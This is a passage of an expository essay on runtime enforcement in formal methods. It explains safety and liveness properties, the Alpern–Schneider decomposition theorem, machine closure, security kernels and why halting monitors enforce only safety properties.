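# Why runtime enforcement can guarantee safety properties but not liveness

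## Executions, properties and the powers of a runtime enforcer

Runtime enforcement is a technique for keeping a running system within a specification. A separate mechanism, the enforcer, sits between the system and the outside world, checks each action the system attempts, and intervenes when the action would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as does the part of an operating system that shuts down a program for accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. Over the past decade, researchers have also built enforcers for learning agents, which learn tasks by trial and error and so try dangerous actions.

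The two main kinds of rule are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Computer Things, 2020) illustrates safety with an account balance that never falls below zero, and liveness with a library where anyone who requests a book eventually gets a chance to borrow it. Many people in computer security have believed that runtime enforcement can guarantee only safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, found that this is true of enforcers with simple remedies but not of some more powerful ones. Explaining where the belief fails requires fairly exact definitions of a run, a rule, and what an enforcer may do.

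### Runs and rules

An execution records one run of a system as a sequence of states or actions, which is finite if the run stops and infinite if it goes on forever. Infinite executions are useful even though no machine runs forever. A web server, for example, has no planned last step, so any particular length for its execution would be arbitrary. Lamport, who in 1977 was the first to describe safety and liveness, defends infinite executions in his 2024 tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* by comparing them to the set of all integers, which is a convenient idea although nobody can write every integer down.

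A prefix is a finite initial part of an execution. A monitor is a mechanism that reads an execution step by step, so at any moment it has access only to the prefix produced so far.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of acceptable executions. A program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. This definition excludes some requirements that people care about, because whether an execution belongs to the set depends on that execution alone. Ligatti and colleagues mention a policy under which the cryptographic keys used across all runs must follow a uniform distribution. No single run can satisfy or violate this policy. A monitor observes only one run, so it cannot enforce the policy, and the distinction between safety and liveness does not apply to it.

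### A small specification

An example system has four actions: r (a request arrives), s (the system serves it), w (the system waits) and x (the system does something forbidden, such as deleting a customer's records). The specification P requires that x never occurs and that every r is eventually followed by s.

Logicians write such demands with temporal operators. G p, read "always p", holds at a step if p is true at that step and at every later one. F p, read "eventually p", holds at a step if p is true then or at some later step. In this notation

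P = G ¬x ∧ G(r → F s),

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The position of F inside G matters. F s alone asks for a single s, after which the system may ignore everybody. G(r → F s), which Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service, renews the demand at each request. It does not count, however: one s answers every r before it, so r r s is fine.

G F p and F G p are also common nestings. G F p means that p holds infinitely often. For example, a vehicle may exceed the speed limit for a while but must always return below it. F G p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true. For example, copies of a database may disagree at first but must settle on the same contents.

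Here are three infinite executions of the example system.

| Execution | x never occurs | every r is eventually followed by s |
|---|---|---|
| r w s r w s r w s … | holds | holds |
| r s x w w w w … | fails at the third action | holds |
| r w w w w w w … | holds | fails, but at no particular step |

The execution with x in it goes wrong at a definite moment, and nothing the system does afterwards can repair it. The execution that waits forever has no such moment, because an s could still repair it after any number of waits. A good execution in which s comes fifth could also begin with r w w w, so an observer who has read only those four actions cannot tell the good run from the bad one.

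The definitions also have to cover runs that stop. Lamport's convention is to treat a stopped run as though its last state repeated forever. A run that ends after r therefore violates P, because the request is never answered. A run that ends after r s satisfies P, as does the empty execution, which contains no x and no unanswered request.

### From watching to steering

The weakest mechanism only observes an execution and reports what it detects, much as a household smoke alarm reports smoke but does not put out the fire. In software, this is called runtime verification. The tutorial *You Should Better Enforce than Verify* distinguishes verification, which detects misbehaviour, from enforcement, which aims to circumvent it. On the execution r s x, a monitor that only observes can raise an alarm only after x has happened.

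An enforcer that can halt the system can prevent a violation, provided it reads each action before the action takes effect. A fuse is a household example. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) covers software examples such as firewalls, security kernels and reference monitors (components that check every attempt to use a protected resource). If the system attempts x after r s, the enforcer stops it, and only r s takes effect. Such an enforcer works from the steps taken so far and has no information about later ones.

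In the example, halting the system to protect the safety half of P can violate the progress half. Suppose the system attempts x after r w. The enforcer halts it before x occurs, so the request is never answered.

A less drastic enforcer would remove x and let the rest continue. In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker proposed the edit automaton, an enforcer that can suppress the system's actions and insert its own. Their example is a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. If a customer pays and then browses before taking the apples, the enforcer holds back the payment until the apples are taken, then releases both actions together. If a customer takes apples without paying immediately, the enforcer issues a warning and cancels the transaction. Databases handle transactions similarly, making changes visible only once the whole transaction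 has completed. Halting is a special case, because an edit automaton can effectively halt the system by suppressing every further action.

Suppression and insertion have practical limits. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, an enforcer cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the system to receive the reply, and then decide not to send it. It also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not hold.

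The strongest kind of enforcer uses a model of the environment to choose among actions. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal does something similar, braking well before a collision because they know how cars move. For learning agents, this kind of enforcer is usually called a shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields as blocking actions at runtime "based on a model of the world".

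*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives an example that shows why an enforcer needs a model. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving at high speed. An enforcer that waits until the crash is the next event intervenes too late, because no available action can prevent it. A shield's designers instead write down which states can follow each action, including the moves an uncooperative environment might make. They then compute the winning region, the set of states from which a controller can meet the specification whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the system inside that region.

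*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same foresight in a toy world where an agent crosses a slippery grid towards a goal and must not slide into lava. The shield is a table of risks, one for every action in every state, and at each step of training it rules out the actions that are too risky for a chosen threshold. Depending on the threshold, the agent must keep a minimum distance from the lava, so it avoids some tiles that are harmless in themselves. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and it no longer covers the real grid if the floor is more slippery than the designers assumed.

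### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues require any of these mechanisms to be sound and transparent in order to enforce a property. An enforcer is sound if everything it outputs satisfies the property, and transparent if it preserves executions that already satisfy the property. A transparent enforcer may replace a valid execution with an equivalent one, but in the strictest version the output must match the input action for action.

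Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An enforcer that blocks everything turns every run into the empty execution, which satisfies P and many other properties, though not a requirement that s occur at least once. In the framework of Bauer and colleagues, the empty execution satisfies every property, because they assume that not running a program is always acceptable. Nobody would install such an enforcer, because it turns r w s r w s … into the empty execution and the customers get nothing. Schneider likewise notes that replacing a safety policy with a stricter one never lets a violation through, but may forbid harmless runs, and in the limit forbids all of them.

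Overblocking also comes in less extreme forms. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) gives an example of a rule that allows a system to be capable of accepting requests or of sending answers, but not both. An enforcer that suppresses both kinds of action is sound, but it also silences a system that only ever accepts requests and so already obeys the rule. The enforcer observes only the current execution and cannot inspect what else the system might have done.

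Transparency alone is just as easy to satisfy, since an enforcer that never intervenes leaves every execution unchanged, whether valid or invalid. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) objects that transparency puts no limit on what an enforcer does to a system that violates the property. It adds "eventual transparency", which requires the enforcer to stop interfering once the system's remaining behaviour is valid.

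The two demands can conflict, and the conflict is much worse for "eventually" than for "never". They don't conflict when the property is that x never occurs, because the enforcer removes x and changes only executions that were already invalid. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on shields and fairness, gives an example in which an agent can play a or b, and the only requirement is that a occur at least once. Some agents play b forever, so a sound shield must at some point override a b with an a. If it does so on the tenth move, it also overrides an agent that would have played b ten times and then a on the eleventh, even though that agent would have met the requirement without help. Delaying the intervention to the hundredth or millionth move only changes which agent is overridden unnecessarily. An enforcer that can hold actions back might avoid this by releasing nothing until a occurs,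 but a shield has to let some action through at every step.

### What a guarantee requires

Whether an enforcer can guarantee a property seems to depend on two things that are easy to confuse: whether a finite observation can show that the execution has broken the property or is about to, and whether the enforcer can bring about whatever is missing.

An enforcer can guarantee that "x never occurs", at least when x has to pass through it. It can detect each attempt at x and refuse it, which requires no skill or resources.

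For the property "every r is eventually followed by s", it is unclear both when an enforcer should act and what it can do. No number of waits shows that s will never come. The designers could give up on certainty and have the enforcer act after a thousand waits, but it would then need an s to insert. This is easy if serving a request means writing a line to a log. Bauer and colleagues describe a harder case, in which two parties have agreed to exchange signed documents and only one has signed. The enforcer can neither make the other party sign nor forge the signature.

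The two questions can also have different answers. A deadline makes violations observable in finite time. Lamport notes that even "this happens in less than a billion years" is a safety property, because a finite part of the run is enough to show the failure. But if a server must respond within 100 milliseconds, an enforcer that sees the deadline approaching still needs a response to send. An enforcer that could serve requests at will, however, would never need to detect a violation. It could block every x, insert s directly after every r, and satisfy P on every run. It would not be transparent, because it would change r w s to r s w s even though the system was about to serve the request itself.

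## 1977 to 1991: every property splits into a safety part and a liveness part

The specification P combines a safety property (x never occurs) with a liveness property (an s eventually follows every r). Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is equivalent to the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The theorem is useful for enforcement because it isolates the safety part, whose violations show up in a finite prefix, so an enforcer can check it while the system runs.

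### Two methods of proof

Safety and liveness began as a division between methods of proof. In 1967 Robert Floyd published a way to prove partial correctness and termination for programs meant to compute an answer and stop. Partial correctness means that the program never stops with a wrong answer, and termination means that it does stop. Lamport was writing programs in which several processes run at once, and few of these were meant to stop. He recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) that both notions therefore needed generalising. Partial correctness became safety and termination became liveness. Lamport borrowed the names from Petri nets, a diagram notation for parallel processes.

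Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) works through a program with two processes. A producer puts messages into a buffer that has room for b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer, n, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step leaves true. The buffer starts empty, the producer adds a message only after finding room, and the consumer removes one only after finding a message. The proof also has to cover interference, because the consumer may act after the producer checks for room but before it adds its message. The buffer still has room in that case, since the consumer can only make more.

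The liveness property is that messages keep flowing: the total number of sends and receipts eventually passes any bound. An invariant cannot prove this, because a program that does nothing also keeps every invariant true. Lamport first has to rule out executions that freeze one of the processes forever. The total must then eventually rise, because the consumer can take a message if the buffer holds one, and the producer can add one if the buffer is empty.

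Many liveness proofs use a well-founded argument, which works by counting down. Suppose three jobs are ahead of a request in a server's queue. Each finished job lowers the number by one, and a natural number cannot decrease forever, so the server must reach the request. Lamport came to find the 1977 version of the method "complicated and ugly". In *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, he and Owicki switched to temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli had introduced to computer science in 1977, but they still used countdown arguments.

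An enforcer can reuse the invariance argument because that argument concerns one step at a time. The enforcer only has to check whether the action the system is attempting would break the invariant, given the current state. The countdown argument depends on the server continuing to finish jobs, and no prefix can confirm that it will.

### The definitions of 1985

The 1977 descriptions were informal. Lamport gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984, but it works only for properties unaffected by "stuttering", the repetition of a state. Alpern and Schneider removed that restriction and added a formal definition of liveness. They define both terms only for infinite executions and treat stopped runs as Lamport does.

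Let σ and β stand for infinite sequences and α for a finite one. Let σ[i] be the first i steps of σ, and let αβ be α followed by β. A property Q is a safety property if

∀σ (σ ∉ Q → ∃i ∀β: σ[i]β ∉ Q),

and a liveness property if

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ Q.

Q is a safety property if every unacceptable execution has a prefix that no continuation can make acceptable. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence has a continuation that makes it acceptable.

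"x never occurs" is a safety property, because once an x occurs, no continuation can satisfy the property. "An s eventually follows every r" is a liveness property, because any prefix can be extended with s w w w … to satisfy it. The whole specification P is neither. It is not a liveness property, because a prefix that contains x cannot be extended to satisfy P. It is not a safety property, because r w w w … violates P even though each of its prefixes can be extended to satisfy P.

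Under these definitions, a bad thing has to happen at an identifiable step, but a good thing need not. Alpern and Schneider give the example of starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often. The good thing here is an infinite collection of events, so no single step completes it.

Alpern and Schneider first defend their definition of liveness by arguing that no definition could be looser. If a property fails their test, some prefix α has no acceptable continuation. Reaching α is then a bad thing that the property rules out, so the property is at least partly a safety property.

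Stricter definitions of liveness leave out properties that look like clear cases of it. "Absolute liveness" requires that an acceptable execution stay acceptable whatever finite sequence is put before it. Guaranteed service fails this test. The execution w w w … is acceptable because it contains no requests, but putting a single r in front of it creates a request that nobody serves. "Uniform liveness" requires a single continuation that makes every prefix acceptable. Guaranteed service has one, s w w w …, but other plausible liveness properties do not. For example, a machine might be required to eventually switch its light on permanently if its first input was 1, and off permanently if it was 0. Every prefix has an acceptable continuation, but no single continuation works for both inputs.

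Alpern and Schneider admit that nobody can prove such a definition correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" have no exact meaning beforehand. Researchers did disagree about some cases. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, note that Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck classified "p until q" as liveness. An example is a lift whose doors must stay shut until it reaches a floor, and which must reach one. Under the 1985 definitions this is a mixture, because doors that open early are a bad thing that no later arrival can undo. Tripakis (2019), in the lecture slides *Formal Specification*, writes the split as

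p U q = F q ∧ (p W q).

U means "until". W means "weak until", which requires p to hold until q does but does not require q ever to hold. So F q requires the lift to reach a floor eventually, and p W q forbids the doors from opening before it does.

### Executions as points in a space

The proof that every property splits this way uses an idea that Alpern and Schneider credit to Gordon Plotkin. Plotkin treated executions as points in a space, where two executions are close together if they agree for many steps before they differ. In Lamport's version, from *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs* (1993), two executions that first differ at step k are 1/k apart. For example, r w w w w … and r w w w s … first differ at the fifth step, so they are 1/5 apart.

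With a distance, it makes sense to speak of limits. Take the executions in which the system waits longer and longer before serving a single request:

r s w w w …
r w s w w w …
r w w s w w w …

The distances between these executions and r w w w … shrink towards zero (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on), so the sequence converges to the execution in which the system waits forever. The system serves the request in every execution in the sequence, but not in the limit.

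Mathematicians call a set closed if it contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members. On the number line, the interval from 0 to 1 is closed if it includes both endpoints. The set of executions with guaranteed service is not closed, as the growing waits show. Safety properties are exactly the closed sets. Suppose that members of a safety property Q converge to some σ outside Q. By the definition of safety, σ has a prefix with no continuation in Q. But members of the sequence that are close enough to σ begin with that prefix, and they are in Q, which is a contradiction. Conversely, suppose that Q is closed and σ is outside it. If every prefix of σ had a continuation in Q, those continuations would converge to σ, so σ would be in Q. Some prefix of σ therefore has no continuation in Q, so Q is a safety property.

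A set is dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every point in the space. The fractions are dense on the number line because there is a fraction within any distance, however small, of any number. Liveness properties are exactly the dense sets of executions. Two executions are close when they share a long prefix, and for every finite prefix, a liveness property contains an execution that begins with it.

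The geometry also describes what a monitor can detect. After k steps, a monitor has narrowed the execution down to a small region containing every execution that begins with those k steps. If the execution lies outside a closed set, the region eventually shrinks until it lies wholly outside the set, and the monitor can report a violation. If the set is dense, the region contains members of the set however long the monitor waits.

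### The proof

For any property Q, let cl(Q), the closure of Q, be the set of executions σ such that every prefix of σ begins some execution in Q. These are the executions that an observer, reading step by step, would never have grounds to rule out. Every member of Q belongs to cl(Q), but cl(Q) may contain more. Let L be the property

L = Q ∪ ¬cl(Q),

where ¬cl(Q) is the set of all executions outside the closure. The theorem is that cl(Q) is a safety property, L is a liveness property, and an execution is in Q exactly when it is in both.

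1. *cl(Q) is a safety property.* If σ is outside cl(Q), then some prefix α of σ begins no execution in Q. Every other execution that starts with α is outside cl(Q) for the same reason, so no continuation can repair α.

2. *cl(Q) is the smallest safety property that contains Q.* Let R be any safety property that contains Q, and let σ be outside R. Some prefix of σ has no continuation in R, and hence none in Q, so σ is outside cl(Q) as well. Therefore R contains all of cl(Q).

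3. *L is a liveness property.* Take any finite sequence α. If α has a continuation in Q, that continuation is in L. If it has none, then every continuation of α lies outside cl(Q), so every continuation is in L.

4. *The two together give back Q.* By ordinary set algebra,

cl(Q) ∩ (Q ∪ ¬cl(Q)) = (cl(Q) ∩ Q) ∪ (cl(Q) ∩ ¬cl(Q)) = Q ∪ ∅ = Q.

The third step is the most important. Every prefix must have a continuation in L, including the prefixes that Q rules out. L therefore contains every execution that extends a ruled-out prefix. Adding these executions doesn't change the intersection of L and cl(Q), because cl(Q) excludes them.

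The proof uses little that is specific to sequences. Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, extend it to properties of infinite trees, which represent all the choices open to a system instead of a single run. They show that the same short algebraic argument works for a wide class of closure operations.

### The split in the example

The closure of P is easy to find. A prefix that contains no x begins some execution in P, because s w w w … can follow it. A prefix that contains x begins none. So cl(P) consists of the executions in which x never appears:

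cl(P) = G ¬x.

The liveness part is P together with everything outside cl(P), which means every execution in which x occurs:

L = F x ∨ G(r → F s),

where ∨ means "or". In words, either x occurs at some point or an s eventually follows every r. This is a liveness property, because s w w w … repairs any prefix, whether or not the prefix contains x. The intersection also comes out right. If x never occurs, then the only way to satisfy L is to serve every request, and that is P.

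| Execution | Safety part: x never occurs | Liveness part: x occurs, or an s eventually follows every r | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| r w s r w s … | holds | holds | holds |
| r s x w w w … | fails | holds | fails |
| r x w w w … | fails | holds | fails |
| r w w w w … | holds | fails | fails |

No execution can fail both parts, because the liveness part accepts everything that the safety part excludes. This can look odd, as in the execution r x w w w …, where the system ignores a customer and then deletes the customer's records, and the deletion makes the liveness part true.

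A designer would never write such a requirement and can use the simpler G(r → F s) instead, which is also a liveness property and also gives P when combined with G ¬x. The construction yields L because it is the weakest liveness property that gives P when combined with cl(P). Any such property must agree with P on executions inside the closure, and L allows every execution outside it.

### Adding liveness properties together

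Alpern and Schneider's other results are a warning against reading too much into the labels. They proved that if a system has at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. The proof takes two states, or in the example two actions, such as w and s. Let A be the set of executions that end in w forever, and B the set of those that end in s forever. Both are liveness properties, because any prefix can lead into an endless run of either action. They have no execution in common. So for any property Q,

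(Q ∪ A) ∩ (Q ∪ B) = Q ∪ (A ∩ B) = Q.

Adding members to a dense set leaves it dense, so Q ∪ A and Q ∪ B are liveness properties. The rational and irrational numbers are a similar pair of sets, since both are dense in the number line and they have no members in common.

If Q is the rule that x never occurs, the two liveness properties are "x never occurs, or the system eventually waits forever" and "x never occurs, or the system eventually serves forever". Neither excludes any prefix on its own, but together they ban x. The designers of an enforcer therefore cannot conclude that there is nothing to block just because each requirement is a liveness property. They have to take the closure of all the requirements combined. According to Alpern and Schneider, Plotkin was unhappy with their definition of liveness because the intersection of liveness properties is not always a liveness property.

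Any intersection of safety properties is a safety property, and so is the union of any two. The negation of a safety property can be a liveness property, as when "x never occurs" becomes "x eventually occurs", but safety and liveness are not opposites. Manolios and Trefler repeat small examples by Martin Rem in which a property and its negation are of the same kind. "The first symbol is a" and "the first symbol is not a" are both safety properties, while "a occurs finitely often" and "a occurs infinitely often" are both liveness properties.

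The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that accepts every execution. Safety properties are closed sets, which equal their own closure, and liveness properties are dense sets, whose closure is the whole space. A set that is both must therefore be the whole space. Any property that excludes an execution is exactly one of a safety property, a liveness property or a mixture of the two.

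### Reading the split off an automaton

The closure of a property is usually an infinite set, so the 1985 proof does not give engineers a way to compute it. Alpern and Schneider's 1987 paper gives a way for properties that a Büchi automaton can describe. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite sequence one symbol at a time. Some of its states are marked as accepting, and it accepts a sequence if it passes through accepting states infinitely often.

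An automaton for P needs only two states, idle (no request is outstanding) and pending (at least one is). It starts in idle, the only accepting state.

| State | r | s | w | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle (accepting) | go to pending | stay | stay | no transition |
| pending | stay | go to idle | stay | no transition |

The automaton can reject a sequence in two ways. It may read a symbol for which it has no transition, as happens with x, and this corresponds to a bad thing happening. Or it may run forever without returning to an accepting state, as happens with r w w w …, which leaves it in pending. This corresponds to the absence of a good thing.

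To get the safety part, Alpern and Schneider first delete every state from which no accepting state is reachable, then make all the remaining states accepting. In the example there is nothing to delete, and once pending is an accepting state, the automaton rejects a sequence only if it contains x, so the property it accepts is cl(P). The deletion matters for automata that handle errors differently. If x led to a "broken" state in which the automaton stayed forever without accepting, skipping the deletion would make that state accepting and let every x through.

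To get the liveness part, they keep the original accepting states and add one that the automaton can never leave. Every transition missing from the original automaton now leads there. In the example, x takes the automaton to this new state, where it accepts whatever follows. The new automaton accepts a sequence if x occurs or if the automaton keeps returning to idle, which is the property L found above.

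This construction works for deterministic automata, in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. The earlier report version of *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider 1986) covered only these automata, which can't express every property. For example, no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences in which p eventually becomes true and stays true. A nondeterministic one can, by guessing when p becomes true for good. The 1987 paper also covers nondeterministic automata, by pairing the original automaton with a second one that accepts every sequence outside the closure.

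Alpern and Schneider also used the automata to connect the definitions with the two methods of proof that Lamport had used. To show that a program satisfies a property, a proof must rule out both ways the automaton could reject a run. Showing that the program never triggers a missing transition requires an invariance argument. Showing that the automaton never gets stuck among non-accepting states requires a countdown, a quantity that falls with every step the program takes while the automaton is in those states. In the example, this would be the number of jobs ahead of the outstanding request. The proof of a safety property needs no countdown, because all the states of its automaton can be accepting. The proof of a liveness property needs a countdown and some invariants to support it. Programmers had known this from experience, and Alpern and Schneider proved it for properties that deterministic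 Büchi automata can describe.

An enforcer can use the safety automaton almost directly, by following its transitions as the system runs and refusing any action that has no transition. Schneider later used similar automata to model monitors that can only halt a system, and argued that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. An enforcer cannot use the original automaton's acceptance condition this way, because the condition depends on what happens infinitely often, and after any finite number of steps the run could still satisfy or violate it.

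### Machine closure

In practice, designers usually write the two parts separately rather than computing them from a single property. They write rules about what the system may do, then demands about what it must eventually do, and hope that the two lists don't conflict, though sometimes they do.

Suppose the designers of the example system add a security rule. If the system waits while a request is pending, the session locks permanently and s may never occur again. This is a safety property, since an s after the lock would be a definite violation. The prefix r w breaks no safety rule, because it contains no x and no s after the lock. But the request is still pending, and the system may no longer serve it. The demand for service and the lock together imply that the system must never wait while a request is pending, although none of the safety rules state this.

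Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, which appeared in a journal in 1991, introduced a name for specifications that avoid this trap. Let M be the safety property that the rules express, and L the property that expresses the demands for progress. The pair is machine closed if

M = cl(M ∩ L).

Equivalently, every finite sequence that obeys M can be extended to an infinite execution that satisfies both M and L. The rule "x never occurs" and the demand for service form a machine-closed pair. If the locking rule is added to M, the pair is no longer machine-closed, because r w obeys M but no infinite continuation of it satisfies both M and L.

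Abadi and Lamport needed the condition to prove that a detailed description of a system correctly implements a more abstract one. In their method, a state machine describes the permitted steps and a separate property covers progress. Engineers can then compare two state machines one step at a time, which is much easier than comparing infinite executions. This comparison is of little use if the progress property can also impose safety requirements. In the extreme case, the state machine could permit every step and the progress property could contain the whole specification.

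Apt, Francez and Katz reached nearly the same condition in *Appraising fairness in languages for distributed programming* (1988) by studying schedulers, the programs that decide which process runs next. A scheduler has to be fair, for instance by running every process that stays ready to run. They called their condition feasibility, and wanted it to stop a scheduler from "painting itself into a corner". If the fairness requirement is feasible, the scheduler can follow the program's rules one step at a time without ever making fairness impossible. In a note on *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport explains that Apt and colleagues defined feasibility for a whole programming language, whereas machine closure applies to a single specification. He regards machine closure as the only sensible formal definition of fairness.

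In 1990 Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber argued that every specification should be machine closed. They also criticised the 1985 definitions for allowing an "anomaly", in which a liveness property implicitly rules out some finite behaviour. *Preserving Liveness* (1991) was a reply by Abadi, Alpern, Apt, Francez, Katz, Lamport and Schneider, a group that included most of the people who had shaped the theory. They agreed that most reasonable specifications will be machine closed, but thought it neither possible nor desirable to forbid the rest. Some abstract specifications are simpler without machine closure, and common proof steps, such as replacing an abstract variable with a concrete one, can destroy it. In their view, the difficulty "lies in the nature of liveness, not in its definition".

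That reply concerns specifications used in proofs, and the case for Dederichs and Weber is stronger when an enforcer has to apply the specification to a running system. In the locking example, an enforcer that checked only the written safety rules would allow r w, which breaks none of those rules but leaves the run unable to satisfy the whole specification. Lamport wrote in 1993 that a lack of machine closure usually indicates a mistake, since designers normally intend the safety part to contain every safety requirement. The remedy is to compute the closure of the entire specification and enforce that. The enforcer in the locking example would then prevent the system from waiting while a request is pending, if it has the power to do so.

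Enforcing the closure ensures that every prefix the enforcer lets out has some continuation that satisfies P, but it does not make the system produce that continuation. In the original example, the enforcer blocks every x. If the system waits forever after a request, the run stays in cl(P) but violates P.

The guarantee that a continuation exists is also weaker than it may sound, because the definition does not specify who must bring it about. When only one party to the exchange of signed documents has signed, the exchange is still completable under machine closure, because the other party could sign. The winning region, which shields use, is stricter and excludes any state in which success depends on another party's cooperation.

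## 1989 to 2000: a monitor that can only halt enforces only safety

An enforcer that blocks every x keeps the example system inside cl(P), but customers may still wait forever. Engineers ran into the same limit when they tried to prevent accidents by borrowing the security kernel from computer security. A security kernel is a small, fairly simple component that guarantees the security of a whole system.

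### Kernels and faults of commission

In *Kernels for Safety?* (1989), which originated at a 1986 symposium in Glasgow, Rushby asked whether a kernel could guarantee more than security. He concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee that "certain faults of commission will not occur". A fault of commission is doing something wrong, rather than failing to do something necessary (a fault of omission).

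Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out Rushby's argument formally. Let op\* be the set of all finite sequences of operations, including operations by software outside the kernel. To guarantee a rule K, a kernel must ensure that

∀α ∈ op\*: K(α).

So K has to hold whatever the rest of the software does, even if an adversary wrote it. Ammann's example is a set of traffic lights. If two directions conflict, at least one of them must have a red light, and a light must stay yellow for a set time before it turns red. The kernel can refuse any change that would break these rules. But a junction where every light stays red forever also obeys them. In the formula, op\* includes the empty sequence, so any K must hold for a system that has done nothing.

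Failing to act can be as dangerous as acting wrongly. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005, on a flight from Hong Kong to London. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps. The one in charge produced the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them over the data bus, so they never reached the pumps. The crew made an emergency landing in Amsterdam. A kernel that only blocked wrong commands would not have prevented this, because there were no wrong commands to block.

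In 2000, Schneider reached the same conclusion as Rushby had in 1989, but he considered Rushby's argument informal and too closely tied to the operations a kernel provides. His version isolates the assumptions that matter and applies to any mechanism that meets them.

### Three conditions on an enforceable policy

Schneider called the class of mechanisms EM, for execution monitoring. A mechanism in EM observes the steps of a running system and terminates the system if it is about to violate the policy. Compilers and theorem provers are outside the class because they analyse a program's text to deduce properties of all its possible runs. Tools that modify a program before it runs are also outside the class.

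Schneider defined a policy very broadly, as any test on the set of executions a system can produce, to avoid making the result true by definition. A policy that some mechanism in EM enforces must meet three conditions.

**The policy applies to each execution separately.** The monitor observes only one run, so there must be a test D on single executions, and a system satisfies the policy exactly when

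D(σ) holds for every execution σ that the system can produce. (1)

Information-flow policies fail this condition. Suppose a harmless program holds a secret bit and prints a random bit, so that all four combinations of the two are possible and the printed bit reveals nothing. A leaky program prints the secret bit itself, so only the two runs with matching bits are possible. Both of those runs are also possible for the harmless program, so any test that accepts every run of the harmless program also accepts every run of the leaky one.

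**A rejected prefix stays rejected.** For every finite sequence α,

¬D(α) → ∀β: ¬D(αβ). (2)

Suppose D rejects the run r, because the request has not been served, but accepts r s, in which it has. The system might stop at any time, including right after r, so the monitor can prevent the unacceptable run only by refusing r. This also makes r s impossible.

**Every rejection comes after finitely many steps.** In symbols,

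¬D(σ) → ∃i: ¬D(σ[i]). (3)

A monitor that rejects an infinite run must do so after a finite number of steps, because the run has no end.

These conditions lead directly to the definition of safety. Let Q be the set of executions that pass D, and take any σ outside Q. By (3), some prefix σ[i] fails the test. By (2), every continuation of that prefix fails too. Therefore

σ ∉ Q → ∃i ∀β: σ[i]β ∉ Q,

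which is the definition of a safety property, except that Schneider counts finite runs as executions in their own right.

Conversely, every safety property Q satisfies (2) and (3). If σ is outside Q, some prefix σ[i] has no continuation in Q. A prefix counts as a continuation of itself, so σ[i] is also outside Q, which gives (3). If a finite α is outside Q, some prefix of α has no continuation in Q. Every continuation of α also continues that prefix, so it is outside Q too, which gives (2). Conditions (2) and (3) together are therefore equivalent to safety.

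Monitors that can only halt a system combine easily. If one monitor bans a particular action and another limits how often the system may write to disk, running both enforces both rules. Schneider therefore suggests writing a large policy as a collection of small ones, which are easier to understand and whose monitors can run on different parts of a system.

### Security automata

Schneider also gave a general design for these monitors, the security automaton. It has a set of states (possibly infinitely many), one or more initial states, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and input symbol, where each symbol stands for a step of the system. This is the safety automaton that Alpern and Schneider had described in 1987.

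To enforce a policy, the monitor simulates the automaton alongside the system and terminates the system before it takes a step for which the automaton has no transition.

Schneider gives the example of a two-state automaton that enforces a rule on downloaded programs that users don't fully trust. Such a program may send messages and read files, but it may not send a message after reading a file, because the message could contain what it read.

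| State | FileRead | Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| no file read (initial) | go to "file read" | stay | stay |
| file read | stay | no transition | stay |

Suppose a program attempts Send, FileRead, Compute, Send. The first Send goes through and leaves the automaton in its initial state. FileRead moves it to "file read", and Compute leaves it there. That state has no transition for Send, so the monitor terminates the program before the second message is sent.

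This rule is stricter than its purpose requires. A program that reads a file and then sends only the time of day leaks nothing, but the monitor halts it anyway. Since "no information leaks" fails condition (1), no monitor in EM can enforce exactly that policy. Such a monitor can only enforce a property that rules out some harmless runs along with the leaks.

Schneider's example from electronic commerce is closer to the specification P. Let pay(C) mean that customer C requests and pays for a service, and let serve(C) mean that C receives it. Once a provider has taken C's money, the policy forbids it to do anything except serve C. In the automaton, pay(C) leads to a state whose only transition is for serve(C).

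Suppose Ann pays and the provider then tries to take another customer's money. The automaton has no transition for this, so the monitor terminates the provider. The policy holds, but Ann has paid and not been served. The provider could also have stopped after taking her payment, and the monitor would not have intervened. Ann would prefer a policy under which payment guarantees service, but Schneider points out that a security automaton cannot express such a policy because it is not a safety property.

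### The halting dilemma

A better automaton would not help Ann, because the obstacle affects every monitor that works only from the actions it has read and can only halt the system, even one with unlimited memory and computing power.

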